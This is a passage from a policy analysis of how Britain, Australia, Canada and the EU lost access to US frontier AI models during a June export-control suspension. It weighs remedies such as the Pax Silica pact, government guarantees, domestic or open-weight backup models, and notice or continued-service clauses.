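Pax Silica is a US-led pact to secure AI supply chains, including minerals, energy and chips. Britain and Australia were among the seven countries that launched it in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The signatories declared that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Their declaration, attached to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), lists frontier models among the areas for partnership.

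This is a promise to try, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as non-binding. Some observers expected more, and in early 2026 Gulf News' *Pax Silica* said that members would gain preferred access to frontier AI systems.

Membership in Pax Silica did not give allies better access in June. Britain and Australia lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. The EU signed the declaration on 25 June, while the export controls were still in force (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The next day, Commerce let only American organisations return to Mythos 5. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the pact, yet Canada got Fable 5 back at the same time as the founding members.

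Asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative said American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Helberg said the United States was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that its friends and partners would not be attacked. Those partners also wanted to use the models to defend themselves.

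Membership may have helped in other ways. India received its oral assurance around the June summit, and members might have fared better than outsiders in a longer dispute. But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the pact as more transactional than Biden-era policy, and the pact did not give members dependable access to models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join the pact and use American technology where they could, but said, "We'll build around what we can't."

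In November, Australia was still helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). An ally in that position would do better to put its contribution and its access in the same agreement than to contribute first and hope for access later.

### Government guarantees, domestic models and other suppliers

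Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski want Britain to seek access guarantees from the US government instead of relying on commercial contracts. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises their paper. Their case is strong for cut-offs like the one in June, because the US government caused it and only the US government could have promised not to. But a government guarantee would not keep a bankrupt developer running, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that some AI companies depend on huge investment. An ally would therefore still need terms with its supplier.

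They also propose that, in case the guarantee fails, governments record loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms, deploy frontier AI locally, and keep paying for basic security. They argue that basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection per pound than training an advanced model.

Washington has its own reason to offer guarantees early, because allies who fear losing access may build alternatives. According to the Surrey paper, the possibility of losing GPS prompted Europe to fund its own satellite system, Galileo. Chavez writes that Europe was already building Galileo when Washington made its strongest promise to keep GPS open, and that Europe continued despite the promise.

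A domestic frontier model would reduce dependence on American developers, but none of the four allies could easily afford one. Merchant compares a proposal for the Australian government to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years with an estimate of about US$500 billion for frontier development. The United States Studies Centre's separate commentary cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. A country that could pay for one training run would still need data centres, researchers and money for the next model.

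France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI, but according to the commentary, none has matched the leading American or Chinese models. A domestic model would probably also run on American-designed chips. Caribou's *The off switch problem* calls the pursuit of national champions "largely a trap".

Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, still want a sovereign backup. They suggest that Britain, Canada and Australia pool money, expertise and data to build an open-source model. Sharing the cost would help, but they give no budget or performance target. They are also prepared for planning and development to take a decade, which is far too slow to replace a restricted model whose advantage lasts months.

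RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a more modest partnership in which Britain and Canada would buy, test and deploy AI together. It argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most uses. This is probably true of factories and much of healthcare, but less so of cyber defence, where a few months' difference in capability can decide who finds a flaw first. Buying together could also give the two countries more bargaining power over the terms of service.

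Merchant objects that a lagging domestic model meets no strategic need. Such a model would be a poor substitute for Mythos, but it could be enough to keep a service running through an outage. Allies would not have to pay to train one, because they could download an open-weight model about half a year behind the frontier. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Surrey paper notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting their domestic use. If allies had to impose the same restrictions, Washington would control their access to both their main models and their backups.

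Krishnan recommends at least three or four trusted suppliers for a range of technologies. A second American supplier helped in June. An EU spokesman told Axios that the bloc had GPT-5.5-Cyber while it sought access to Mythos. Most allied organisations could afford to keep a second service ready, although they would have to test their software with it. But an order covering every American developer would cut off both services, so the most critical systems also need a fallback that the ally can run itself.

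### Clauses on suspension and continued service

Chavez proposes that allies and trusted partners be cut off only for specific causes, such as sanctions evasion, diversion of technology, serious security breaches or theft of model weights. The limits would protect important public systems only while the partner met its own security commitments. He suggests putting the limits into law after first trying them in the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington gives diplomatic and financial support to AI export packages.

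Allied users had no warning of the suspension in June, and even short notice would have been useful. With three days' notice, a British hospital could have moved its pilot to an older model, and British diplomats could have argued for an exemption before the shutdown. Anthropic probably could not have established all its users' nationalities in that time.

Washington might refuse to give advance warning because a malicious user could exploit the model before access ends, and news of a faulty safeguard could leak. Existing US rules allow officials to revoke an export licence without notice. Chavez would accept a faster track for narrowly defined emergencies, but the Commerce Department would surely have called the events of June an emergency. A more realistic clause would require US officials to call allied governments in confidence before the order takes effect. American officials said they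 had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, so they had time to call allies.

A minimum period of continued service would have helped more. The controls lasted 18 days, so with a 30-day guarantee, named hospitals, utilities and cyber agencies would have kept their access throughout, provided that Anthropic had verified them beforehand.

American officials could reasonably object that a 30-day guarantee would keep a model available when they believed it was dangerous. Chavez suggests intermediate steps, including slower service and a supervised handover. Even after a full cut-off, Chavez would keep AI running for essential services such as healthcare.

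A narrower guarantee could cover only models that had been on general release for, say, six months. It would have changed nothing in June, because Anthropic's older models remained available, but it would protect allies from a broader order. Washington would give up less under this guarantee, because the capabilities of older models are more widely available.

Reasons given in confidence would have helped allies decide what to do, even though they would not have restored anyone's access in June. If the problem was a fault in Fable 5's safeguards, AISI could have helped test the repair. If Washington wanted time to secure its own systems, as one official said, allies needed to know roughly how long that would take.

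Officials might still refuse to share their reasons if doing so would reveal weaknesses in American military systems, or if the real reasons were commercial or political. They might also worry that other allies would demand the same explanation. As a compromise, they could give the legal authority, the type of risk and a review date, but withhold technical details. Chavez also wants the government to justify why any restriction on a whole model must be so broad, and to choose the narrowest restriction that meets the concern. In June, this requirement could have forced officials to explain why vetted allied defenders had to lose access to Mythos 5.

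Lutnick's letter restricted access by nationality rather than location, so hosting the models on allied soil would have made no difference to most users. An Australian using a data centre in Sydney would have lost access just like one using a server in Virginia. Washington can also give orders to any American company that runs a data centre in an allied country.

The result could be different if the ally's own staff ran a copy of the model on a disconnected system, out of reach of a US order. But for this to help in June, Anthropic would have had to deliver the weights in the three days between Fable 5's launch and the order. Washington has a strong reason to refuse such deliveries, because it could not recall a copy. It might more readily allow them for older models. Those would be enough to keep a hospital's systems running but would not give its security team the newest tools.
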